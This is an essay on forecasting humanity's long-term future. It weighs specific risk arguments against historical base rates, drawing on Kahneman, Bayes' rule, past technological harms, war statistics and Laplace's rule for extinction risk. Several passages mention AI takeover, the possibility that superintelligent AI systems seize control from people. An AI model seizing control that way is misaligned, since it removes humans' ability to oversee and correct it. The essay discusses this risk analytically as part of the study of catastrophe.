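# Will the far future go badly? What specific arguments and the record of past technology show

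## The question and the two ways of answering it

Philosophers, economists and forecasters have argued for decades about whether humanity's long-term future will go well or badly. The question became pressing in the mid-twentieth century, when nuclear weapons made it plausible that humanity could destroy itself. In this literature, the "far future" means anything from the next few centuries to the billions of years that descendants of Earth's life might survive. Much of the debate concerns new technology, which could cause a disaster that matters on that scale or make the future much better than the present. People bring two kinds of evidence to the debate. Some reason about particular dangers, such as engineered diseases or AI systems that nobody can control, and tend to end up worried. Others look at how earlier technologies turned out and whether earlier predictions of ruin came true,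 and they tend to be fairly calm.

The worried view is that disaster is coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development, hold an extreme form of this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they regard its arrival as almost certain doom and want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their forecast depends on superintelligence being built, so someone could accept their whole argument and still expect a good far future if they also expected the ban to happen and to hold.

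Others are worried but less sure. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom gives his age as 58 and treats being killed in an AI apocalypse before he reaches 65 as a real possibility. An AI safety researcher concludes in *Have we already lost?* (2026) that disaster has not become both likely and out of the field's control, but reports that he and people around him have grown more pessimistic.

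On the other side, Jerry Kaplan explains in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) why he rejects the forecasts of doom, though he thinks AI carries other real risks. A more general argument for calm does not depend on any view about AI. People have predicted serious harm from one technology after another, and most of those predictions turned out to be exaggerated, so we should heavily discount new ones. How much we should discount them depends on whether the new technology is like the old ones.

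Many of the people who think about this for a living fit neither picture. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), is one. "I call myself a fretful optimist," he told Steven Levy of Wired in a 2026 interview, as Christian reports in *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. He meant that he is excited about how much technology could improve human life but also sees a real possibility of things going wrong. In a 2019 interview, IAI's *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, his phrase was "frightened optimist". He also objected there to choosing between optimism and pessimism, because he considered either one a bias when approaching a complicated question.

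Bostrom's 2026 paper also shows that someone can forecast a high risk of catastrophe and still recommend launching superintelligence, if the goal is to raise the life expectancy of people now alive. Bostrom supposes that these people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 more years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everybody at once, life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If success would raise remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit falls to one third.

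So even someone who put the chance of annihilation at 50%, about as pessimistic as forecasts get, could favour going ahead on Bostrom's main assumptions. The calculation counts only people who are already alive, a restriction Bostrom adopts openly. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will tolerate much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Haggstrom calls the paper's leaning towards speed abhorrent in present circumstances, and he and Bostrom could disagree about that even if they agreed completely on x.

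### Four ways for the future to go badly

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "badly", which covers at least four different outcomes.

The first is extinction, though even here the boundary is not entirely clear. The page for FHI's *Macrostrategy Research Group* defines existential risks partly as events that endanger "Earth-originating, intelligent life", and some such life would still exist if machines replaced humanity and flourished.

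Permanent collapse means that people survive but civilisation falls and never recovers. Forecasting studies often use the term "global catastrophe" for an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which today would be more than 800 million people. Such an event would not count as permanent collapse if the survivors rebuilt civilisation within a few centuries.

Civilisation could survive in a terrible state without ever collapsing. It could continue, perhaps with very advanced technology, under a tyranny that nobody can remove, or in competition so relentless that it destroys whatever made life worth living. Lock-in, where institutions or values become practically impossible to change, would make such a state last into the far future rather than for one bad century.

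The mildest outcome is that people survive and live tolerable lives, but the future falls far short of what was possible. The essay *Varieties of Doom* lists this as a separate variety of doom, in which humanity fails to reach the deathless future some had hoped for. This outcome depends on values more than the others do, since people disagree about what a good future would look like. Futurism reported in 2025 that Bostrom had declared that "the goal is full unemployment". Someone who finds most of life's meaning in work might find that world disappointing.

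The usual umbrella term is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential. The first three outcomes clearly qualify, and the fourth does if the shortfall is large and permanent.

Someone can be hopeful about one of these outcomes without having to be hopeful about the others. The numbers below are invented, but each column is a coherent set of beliefs.

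| Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 1% |
| Permanent collapse | 5% | 1% |
| Survival in a terrible state | 2% | 8% |
| Survival far short of what was possible | 8% | 65% |
| A future close to what was possible | 65% | 25% |

A gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving and B gives it 99%, so a newspaper would probably call A the pessimist. But A is more optimistic about how good the future will be, with a 65% chance that it will be about as good as it could have been, compared with B's 25%.

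Researchers divide the question in this way. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares worlds in which powerful AI comes soon with worlds in which it comes later, and separates the risk that AI systems take control from people from the value of the future if they do not. The essay accepts that takeover is more likely when AI comes soon. More time would also let society deal with the other problems AI brings, which raises the value of a future without takeover, but it would probably leave more of that future in the hands of authoritarian countries, which lowers it. A longer wait could therefore reduce the risk of takeover without adding much to the value of a future that avoids it. *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list of open problems for people who give great weight to the long-term future, asks how faster development affects existential risk. It separately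 asks whether self-interest alone would steer the world somewhere good, which would remain an open question even if the risk of extinction were low.

### A textbook that took eight years

The names for the two kinds of evidence come from psychology, and in particular from an embarrassing episode in the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. He and Dan Lovallo described the episode in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), an article on why people making plans tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

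The team had been meeting for about a year and felt it was doing well. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to get a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The guesses ran from 18 to 30 months, centred on two years. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long similar groups had needed from a comparable stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked whether this team was at least better than the others. The expert thought it was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later, when the ministry had already lost interest.

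The expert's own written guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams and had simply not connected it with his own. In the terms Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later gave to the distinction, he had made his first forecast from the inside view, by reasoning through the details and causes of the case at hand: the chapters already written, the people, the plan. Kahneman's question pushed him to the outside view, a forecast made from how a set of similar past cases turned out. The similar teams were his reference class, and 40% was the base rate of failure in it. (The terms have picked up other meanings, as EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* points out. Some people say "inside view" for an opinion formed without regard to what other people think.)

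Kahneman explains in *Beware the ‘inside view’* where the first forecast went wrong. The team had extrapolated from its early chapters, which were the easy ones, written when enthusiasm was highest. It could not foresee the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay it. Each was too unlikely to plan for, but something of the kind was always likely to happen. The old teams' completion times already included such delays, even those nobody could have listed in advance.

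He also warns that the story is no evidence that the method works, because it was "surely a fluke" that the eight years fell inside the expert's range. Testing the method takes many cases, and the best data come from construction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that rail projects overran their cost forecasts by 44.7% on average, bridges and tunnels by 33.8% and roads by 20.4%, with no improvement over 70 years. Rail passenger numbers were about half of what planners had predicted. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data or crude models were to blame, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved, and they did neither. He attributes them to optimism and to planners who distort the figures to win approval. He recommends gathering comparable finished projects, working out the spread of their results, and placing the new project within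 that spread.

This is good evidence about railways. How much of it carries over to forecasts of catastrophe is less clear, for two reasons.

Knowing that a forecaster took the inside view, reasoning from the details of the case, does not show which way the forecast is likely to be wrong. Flyvbjerg's planners were too hopeful about their own projects, whereas the inside view of the far future usually yields an alarming forecast. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, by the economist Hanson (2005), quotes a review by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that may explain the alarm: once people start building scenarios, they easily talk themselves into far-fetched predictions of any kind. Hanson asks whether futurists overestimate technical change for this reason. They may, but the people building a dangerous technology are also planners, and optimism about their own project can lead them to underestimate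 the danger. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) describes how this happened with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers also took the inside view. They expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

The second reason, which Flyvbjerg concedes, is that the outside view rests on precedent and so can miss outcomes without one. This hardly matters for a tram line, but neither human extinction nor a permanent worldwide tyranny has a precedent. Flyvbjerg adds that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He says the class must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable, but people who apply that rule to the fate of civilisation end up with very different classes.

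### Putting the two together

Kahneman's advice is to start from the base rate and then adjust for what is special about the case. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the size of the adjustment. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 40% becomes 40 to 60, or 2:3:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

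One hypothesis is that Kahneman's team will never finish. Based on the record of similar teams, the odds of that are 2:3. The evidence is the expert's remark that this team is a little below average. If, for illustration, 60% of the teams that gave up were below average and 40% of the teams that finished were, the Bayes factor is 60/40, or 1.5, and the new odds are 2 × 1.5 to 3, or 3:3. The team then has an even chance of failing, which is how Kahneman and Lovallo summed up its position in 1993.

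Before the expert spoke, nobody on the team had considered failure. If they had put the chance of failure at 1 in 50, the odds would have been 1:49, and the same remark would have raised them to 1.5:49, or about 3%. The same evidence leaves one person at 50% and another at 3% entirely because they started from different odds. In the debate about the far future, the outside view usually supplies the starting odds, and arguments about a particular danger supply the Bayes factor. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a factor of 999 to reach an even chance, which means the arguments must be 999 times as likely to look convincing if the world is in danger as if it is safe.

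Factors from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if each piece adds something new. If a team is below average because it is short of money, and we have already adjusted for its being below average, we should not adjust again for the lack of money.

The far future is harder to forecast than a curriculum because there is only one human history, so an expert has no set of completed histories from which to calculate a failure rate. Nobody can wait for the result and learn from it either. Even for forecasts of ten years or more, Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found little to learn from past attempts, partly because forecasters had often worded them too vaguely to score.

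## What past technology did to human and animal life

Optimists who predict the future from the historical record rely mainly on the last two centuries, when human life improved faster than in any earlier period we have evidence about. Child survival is the clearest example. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) collects estimates from ancient Peru, Iron Age Mallorca and 18th-century Bavaria, and in each place about half of all children died before adulthood. The average across 17 hunter-gatherer societies was 49%. By 1950 the share of children dying worldwide was one in four, and it is now about 4%.

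Many of the old figures come from skeletons and written death records, which often miss small children, but population growth offers an independent check. If couples have four children on average, and all of those children grow up and do the same, the population doubles every generation. Couples in the past usually had more than four, yet the world's population grew by only 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700. A large share of those children must have died before they could have children.

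Average life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. Fewer child deaths explain only part of the rise, because adults live longer too. Mahler (2026) estimates in *Extreme Poverty* that the share of people in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, fell from about 60% in 1950 to about 10% today. The 1950 figure is rough because few household surveys exist for that period, so Mahler infers poverty from national economic growth. The number of poor people started falling much later than the share did. It was about 1.5 billion in 1950, based on the 60% estimate, and the World Bank counts around 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026.

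Progress has slowed recently. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, less than half the number in 2000, but the decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. More than half of the world's poorest people now live in countries where extreme poverty grew over the past decade. Mahler calculates that the global rate of extreme poverty will climb back to about 15% by 2050 if every country stays on its current path, so the trend could reverse without any catastrophe.

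Deaths in war are harder to interpret. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked*, an article on a chart by the economist Max Roser, gives a death rate of about 200 per 100,000 people in the Second World War and about 2 per 100,000 in 2000. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports around 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, or roughly 3 per 100,000. Long-run series such as Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* are meant to include deaths from disease and starvation, whereas Uppsala counts only direct deaths from violence, so the comparison makes the present look somewhat better than it should. There were also 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since records began in 1946.

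### Before 1800

Two centuries is a short record for judging what technology does to human life. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, found that only 6 of the 73 charts in Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, a well-known case for progress, started before 1700. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, he tried to trace quality of life back to the beginning of humanity. His best guess is that life got worse when farming began, followed no clear trend for thousands of years, and then improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution to its highest point so far.

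The chart that goes with this guess uses income per person for most of the period it covers. Karnofsky adds a bonus for the time before farming. He assumes that 75% of people then lived in nomadic, fairly equal bands, and he treats that way of life as worth a fourfold increase in income. He admits that the bonus is somewhat arbitrary. The chart's drop at the start of farming comes from this bonus, so other evidence is needed to support it.

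In a companion essay, *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky argues that settled societies brought permanent rulers and often slavery, and perhaps doubled the rate of violent death, with no improvement in child mortality or height to make up for it. Some skeletons suggest that health declined. The anthropologist George Armelagos estimated that life expectancy at birth in one Native American community fell from about 26 years to 19 after it took up farming. This is one community, and estimates of age from old bones are unreliable.

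During the long period that followed, people built larger buildings and made better tools, and income per person rose before about 500 BCE and again after 1000 CE. But European men were no taller in the Middle Ages than in Roman times, and children died at the same rate. Karnofsky thinks it is quite plausible that people in these millennia grew richer and more powerful without becoming better off.

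The optimist's base rate therefore depends on when the record starts. Technology has an excellent record for human beings since 1800 but a mixed one since the first farms. Karnofsky says he could easily change his mind about the longer record. Some archaeologists put prehistoric life expectancy near 20, and if they are right, health may have been improving slowly all along.

### Slavery, war and farm animals

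Even after 1800, some inventions harmed some people while benefiting others. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separated cotton fibre from seeds so quickly that short-fibred cotton became profitable across the American South. Planters wanted more land and more workers, and the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Average income rose steadily over those years, so it does not reflect this harm.

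Industry also changed war. The wars of the 20th century killed around 110 million people, counting those who died from hunger and disease, according to Our World in Data's *War and Peace*. In *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, Karnofsky examined whether such deaths cancel out the long fall in the murder rate, which in Europe goes back to about 1300. He used one historian's list of the hundred deadliest wars and atrocities, including slave trades and man-made famines, to calculate a death rate for each century.

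| Century | Deaths from wars and atrocities per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| 13th | 98 |
| 15th | 21 |
| 17th | 105 |
| 18th | 33 |
| 19th | 45 |
| 20th | 81 |

Karnofsky finds no clear trend in the death rate from wars and atrocities between the 13th century and the 20th. The two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao alone gave the 20th century a rate of about 50 deaths per 100,000 people per year, similar to the murder rate in the most violent countries today. The older figures are uncertain. Genghis Khan's victims make up nearly all of the 13th-century total, and some historians estimate less than half the number Karnofsky used. Still, each century's total depends so heavily on one or two very large events that a few decades without one are weak evidence of a trend.

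None of these series includes animals. In the 20th century, vitamin D supplements let farmers keep chickens indoors all year, and antibiotics helped crowded herds and flocks survive. Our World in Data reports that about 74% of farmed land animals now live in factory farms. That is 23 billion animals at any one time, or nearly three for every person. The estimate comes from the Sentience Institute, which warns that it relies heavily on older figures whose method is unclear. The institute also estimates that farms hold between 39 and 216 billion fish, nearly all of them in factory conditions.

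People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*. That is far more than are alive at any one time, because a chicken raised for meat lives only a few weeks. Karnofsky calls factory farming "a massive negative development" but leaves animals out of his main chart because the total for all sentient beings is so hard to judge. Anyone who gives even modest weight to a chicken's suffering has to consider that technology may have made life on Earth worse overall, even though human life is better than ever.

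### Leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos

Nielsen lists leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos among inventions that people introduced with good intentions but that hurt millions. Leaded petrol and asbestos had critics early on, but nobody recognised the danger of CFCs for more than 40 years. Once warned, governments took very different lengths of time to act.

American petrol stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923, after engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Within two years, the compound had killed several workers in the plants that made it, and in 1925 Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, warned that exhaust fumes would endanger the public. The companies answered that nobody had proved harm at such low doses, and for decades they paid for most of the research on the question. The United States started to cut lead in the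 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet clean-air rules. Average blood lead levels in Americans then fell by more than three quarters in little over a decade. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had also found the lead additive, developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were safer in the kitchen. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone protects life on the surface from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal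 Protocol of 1987. Later amendments turned the limits into a ban. Because the gases stay in the air for decades, scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until the 2060s.

In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the damage that asbestos dust did to workers, but Britain did not ban the material until 1999. A government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and researchers confirmed the link with cancer in the 1950s and 1960s. By the time of the ban, lawsuits had bankrupted many American asbestos producers. The harm continues because the cancers appear decades after exposure and because some countries still mined asbestos in the early 2020s, producing more than a million tonnes a year in total.

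### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

Optimists can point to many warnings that did not come true. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed people in that decade, but not on that scale, and food production grew faster than population.

Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would keep making raw materials cheaper and offered to let any pessimist choose the materials and the date. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose a notional $200 each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them any rise in the basket's inflation-adjusted price by 1990, and they would pay him any fall. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper. Ehrlich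 posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the $1,000 basket had lost about 58% of its value.

Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. Economists later reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of them. A bet on 2000 to 2010, when construction in China pushed up demand for metals, would have cost Simon a great deal. Metal prices over ten years depend heavily on booms and recessions, so they are weak evidence about long-run scarcity. The failure of Ehrlich's famine forecast is much better evidence against him, because famine was what he was worried about.

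Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer was also a prediction of environmental disaster, and it was right. Atmospheric scientists led by NASA's Paul Newman later simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing. In the simulation, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Governments acted, so that did not happen. Someone who only counted how many predicted disasters happened would have to class the ozone warning as a failed prediction, like Ehrlich's famine.

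This makes it hard to calculate a rate of false alarms. Before 2000, for example, programmers feared that the Y2K bug would make older software fail when the year arrived, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong. Some people credit the repairs, while others note that countries that had barely prepared also had few problems. A fair count would have to leave out warnings that people acted on, or estimate what would have happened if they hadn't. For the most serious warnings, that estimate is usually disputed.

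### Good averages and rare disasters

Even if the optimist is right about all of this and technology has been very good for people on average, we can learn little from that average about rare events that could outweigh everything else. War is the best-studied example.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Their death tolls fit a power law, a distribution in which extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x^−1.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset notes that if people's heights followed a power law with today's average, most Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

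In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) calculate from two thousand years of data that the true average number of deaths per conflict is considerably higher than the recorded average, because the record is too short to contain enough of the largest conflicts. Similarly, a person in a country of many tiny people and a few giants would badly underestimate the average height until they met a giant.

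Clauset used the power law to test the "long peace", the lull in large wars since 1945. He simulated histories in which nothing about war changed, keeping the historical starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the real ones. About 62% of these histories contained a lull at least as long and as quiet as the one from 1940 to 2003. The real lull would have to last roughly another hundred years to be convincing evidence that the world has become more peaceful. If nothing about war has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

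Clauset rules out only a dramatic change since 1945, so the peace could still be real. His data stop in 2003 and leave out civil wars. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) also finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars, but notes that the risk of dying in battle does seem to have fallen since 1945. Clauset objects that when the population is growing this fast, deaths per head will almost always seem to decline, even if wars are as large and as frequent as before. Deaths per head is still the right measure of a person's own chance of dying in a war, but how large wars can get matters more for the risk of a war that ends civilisation. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, find that very large civil wars tend to calm down, whereas wars between states carry a persistent risk of escalating further.

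The same difficulty applies to technology in general. Imagine that every major invention has a 1% chance of ruining civilisation and otherwise makes life better. The chance of getting through 50 inventions without disaster is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. If inventions are perfectly safe, the chance is 100%. A run of 50 successes is therefore only about 1.65 times as likely in the safe world as in the dangerous one, which makes it weak evidence of safety (a small Bayes factor). Yet in the dangerous world, the next 50 inventions carry a 39% chance of ruin. The calculation also ignores that nobody would be around to record a failure, which complicates any estimate of extinction risk.

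People also ended past harms in a way that might not work for larger ones. Lead, CFCs and asbestos did their damage slowly or partially, so there were healthy people left to measure it, sue the manufacturers and pass laws. An event that killed everyone would leave nobody to do this. Factory farming suggests another limit to this kind of correction, since the animals cannot sue or vote, and the industry has grown for decades even though its conditions are publicly known.

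Optimists can reply that people have become much better at correcting their mistakes. Britain banned asbestos 101 years after Deane's report on it, and the United States banned leaded petrol 71 years after Hamilton's warning. Countries agreed a treaty on CFCs only 13 years after two chemists published the theory that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Medicine has sped up even more. The first measles vaccine came nine years after scientists isolated the virus in 1954, but regulators authorised a Covid vaccine within a year of the publication of the virus's genome. If this continues, past delays make the future look more dangerous than it is.

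Responses have become faster, but that helps only if the dangers have not sped up as well. Covid still killed around 15 million people in its first two years. Nielsen points out that defences do not automatically keep up with threats, because they often require a whole society to coordinate, and institutions change more slowly than technology. He has considerable faith in human ingenuity at the present pace of discovery, but worries that superintelligence could uncover new dangers ten or a hundred times faster. The response to climate change has also been slow. Governments have had clear scientific warnings since at least 1990, but world carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since then.

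CFCs, the optimist's best example, were also an unusually easy problem because a few companies made most of them and substitutes were within reach. Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that the chemical industry could have built its products around bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He said a catastrophic ozone hole would then have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough chemistry to explain it.

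## What survival so far says about the risk of extinction

The years humanity has survived are evidence about its risk of extinction, even though there are no past human extinctions to count. To estimate a probability from those years, a forecaster has to decide which ones to include and how large a risk seemed plausible before counting them.

### From safe years to a probability

The best-known rule for estimating risk from past survival comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it in the 18th century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to extinction, the rule assumes that every year carries the same unknown chance p of ending humanity, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. The chance of surviving n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, so each safe year makes high values of p less credible. After n safe years,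 the estimated risk for the next year is the average of all values of p, weighted by how credible each still is, which equals 1/(n + 2).

If humanity survives that year too, the estimate falls to 1/(n + 3), and so on. The chance of surviving m more years is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because each denominator except the last cancels the numerator that follows it.

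*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. Based on that record, the chance of surviving another century is 200,001/200,101, which leaves an extinction risk of about 0.05%. If we count only the 81 years that nuclear weapons have existed, the chance of survival falls to 82/182, and the risk rises to about 55%.

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,000 only because they use different ranges of years. The shorter record seems right for dangers that did not exist before 1945, but 55% is hard to believe. The rule gives that figure for anything that has not happened since 1945, including both a nuclear war that kills half of humanity and one that kills everybody, although the second must be less likely.

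The problem is the starting assumption that all values of p are equally plausible, which implies a 50% risk in the first year. Someone who applied the rule in 1945 would have given humanity an even chance of reaching 1946 and a 1 in 82 chance of reaching the present. There were good reasons to start with a lower risk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live.

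Statisticians often prefer a different starting assumption, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and close to 1. Under this assumption, the chance of m more safe years is roughly the square root of n/(n + m). For the nuclear age, that gives about a 67% chance of a safe next century, so changing the assumption alone lowers the estimated risk from 55% to 33%.

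A bolder assumption lowers the estimated risk much further. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* suggests that even Laplace should perhaps have given special weight to the possibility that the sun always rises. Someone in 1945 could likewise have thought it 50% likely that nuclear-age technology could not cause extinction, and otherwise agreed with Laplace. Surviving 81 years was certain if extinction was impossible and had a 1 in 82 chance if Laplace's assumption was right. For that person, the odds are now 82 to 1 that extinction is impossible, and the risk for the next century is 55% divided by 83, or about 0.7%. An 81-year record is too short to outweigh any of these starting assumptions, so each of the three figures depends mostly on the assumption behind it.

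Another weakness of the rule is that its answer depends on how the time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten one-year trials gives 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. Their version sets the chance of t more safe years after T safe years at T/(T + t), however the time is divided. This barely changes the nuclear figure, which stays at 55%. They warn that their version, like Laplace's, does poorly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

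It may also be better to count inventions than years. Bostrom has compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, an invention that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a forum post, applies Laplace's rule to that urn, using several definitions of what counts as a draw.

| What counts as one draw | Draws counted since | Risk in the next century |
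|---|---|---|
| One year | The start of farming | 1% |
| One year | About 250 years ago | 28% |
| One year of one person's life | 1750 | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output | 1750 | 90% |

The risk is highest at the bottom of the table because the world economy will probably produce several times as much in the next century as it has since 1750. All four figures are based on Laplace's high starting risk, and the post warns against taking them literally. But if people invent things faster than they used to, a century of future research is riskier than a century of past research, and our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than the number of years suggests.

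### The ceiling on natural risk

The 200,000-year record is much more useful, provided the danger is an old one. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to work out how large the total risk from nature could plausibly be. Our ancestors survived every natural hazard they faced, so the record covers even hazards that nobody has thought of. Adding up the separate risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on would leave those out.

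Their main starting date is about 195,000 years ago, the age of fossils of anatomically modern humans found in Ethiopia. They also tried 315,000 years, the age of similar but more primitive fossils from Morocco, and 2 million years, the age of the genus *Homo*.

If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 87,000, a species has a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At a rate close to zero it is almost certain to last that long, so humanity's survival over that period favours the near-zero rate by a Bayes factor of 10. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million, which raises the Bayes factor to about a million. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues conclude that the annual risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or roughly 0.1% per century.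 If the whole history of *Homo* counts, the probable ceiling falls to 1 in 870,000 a year. A Bayes factor of a million outweighs almost any starting assumption, so the choice of starting assumption, which dominated the nuclear calculation, matters much less here.

Other evidence fits these ceilings. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals implies that a species typically survives for over half a million. Mass extinctions, including the smaller ones, have happened about once every 30 million years. Only volcanoes are hard to reconcile with this pattern, because a recent estimate puts very large eruptions at one every 17,000 years. If each one wiped out humanity, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 would be too low. But humanity survived the worst eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, and people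 in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

Humanity's survival so far doesn't put an upper limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, because the calculation assumes that the danger has stayed the same or fallen since the record began, and our ancestors never faced these dangers. Some natural threats have also changed. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The record is still a little useful for these natural threats. For example, anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must also believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous.

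The same method gives almost no reassurance about the nuclear age. Surviving 81 years provides a Bayes factor of 10 or more only against extinction rates of at least 2.8% a year, and a 2.8% rate would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, though they admit that this part of their argument is much more speculative. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, Kennedy's lower figure gives a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that year. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. The comparison depends on Kennedy's guess and on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is invented.

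### Nuclear near misses

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, was reportedly even gloomier than Kennedy, and certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it (Bostrom 2002, *Existential Risks*). No such war has happened, which raises the question of how close the world has come to one.

Two of the best-known incidents happened in the early 1960s. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stopped one of them from exploding. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its crew had a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain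 wanted to fire, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it.

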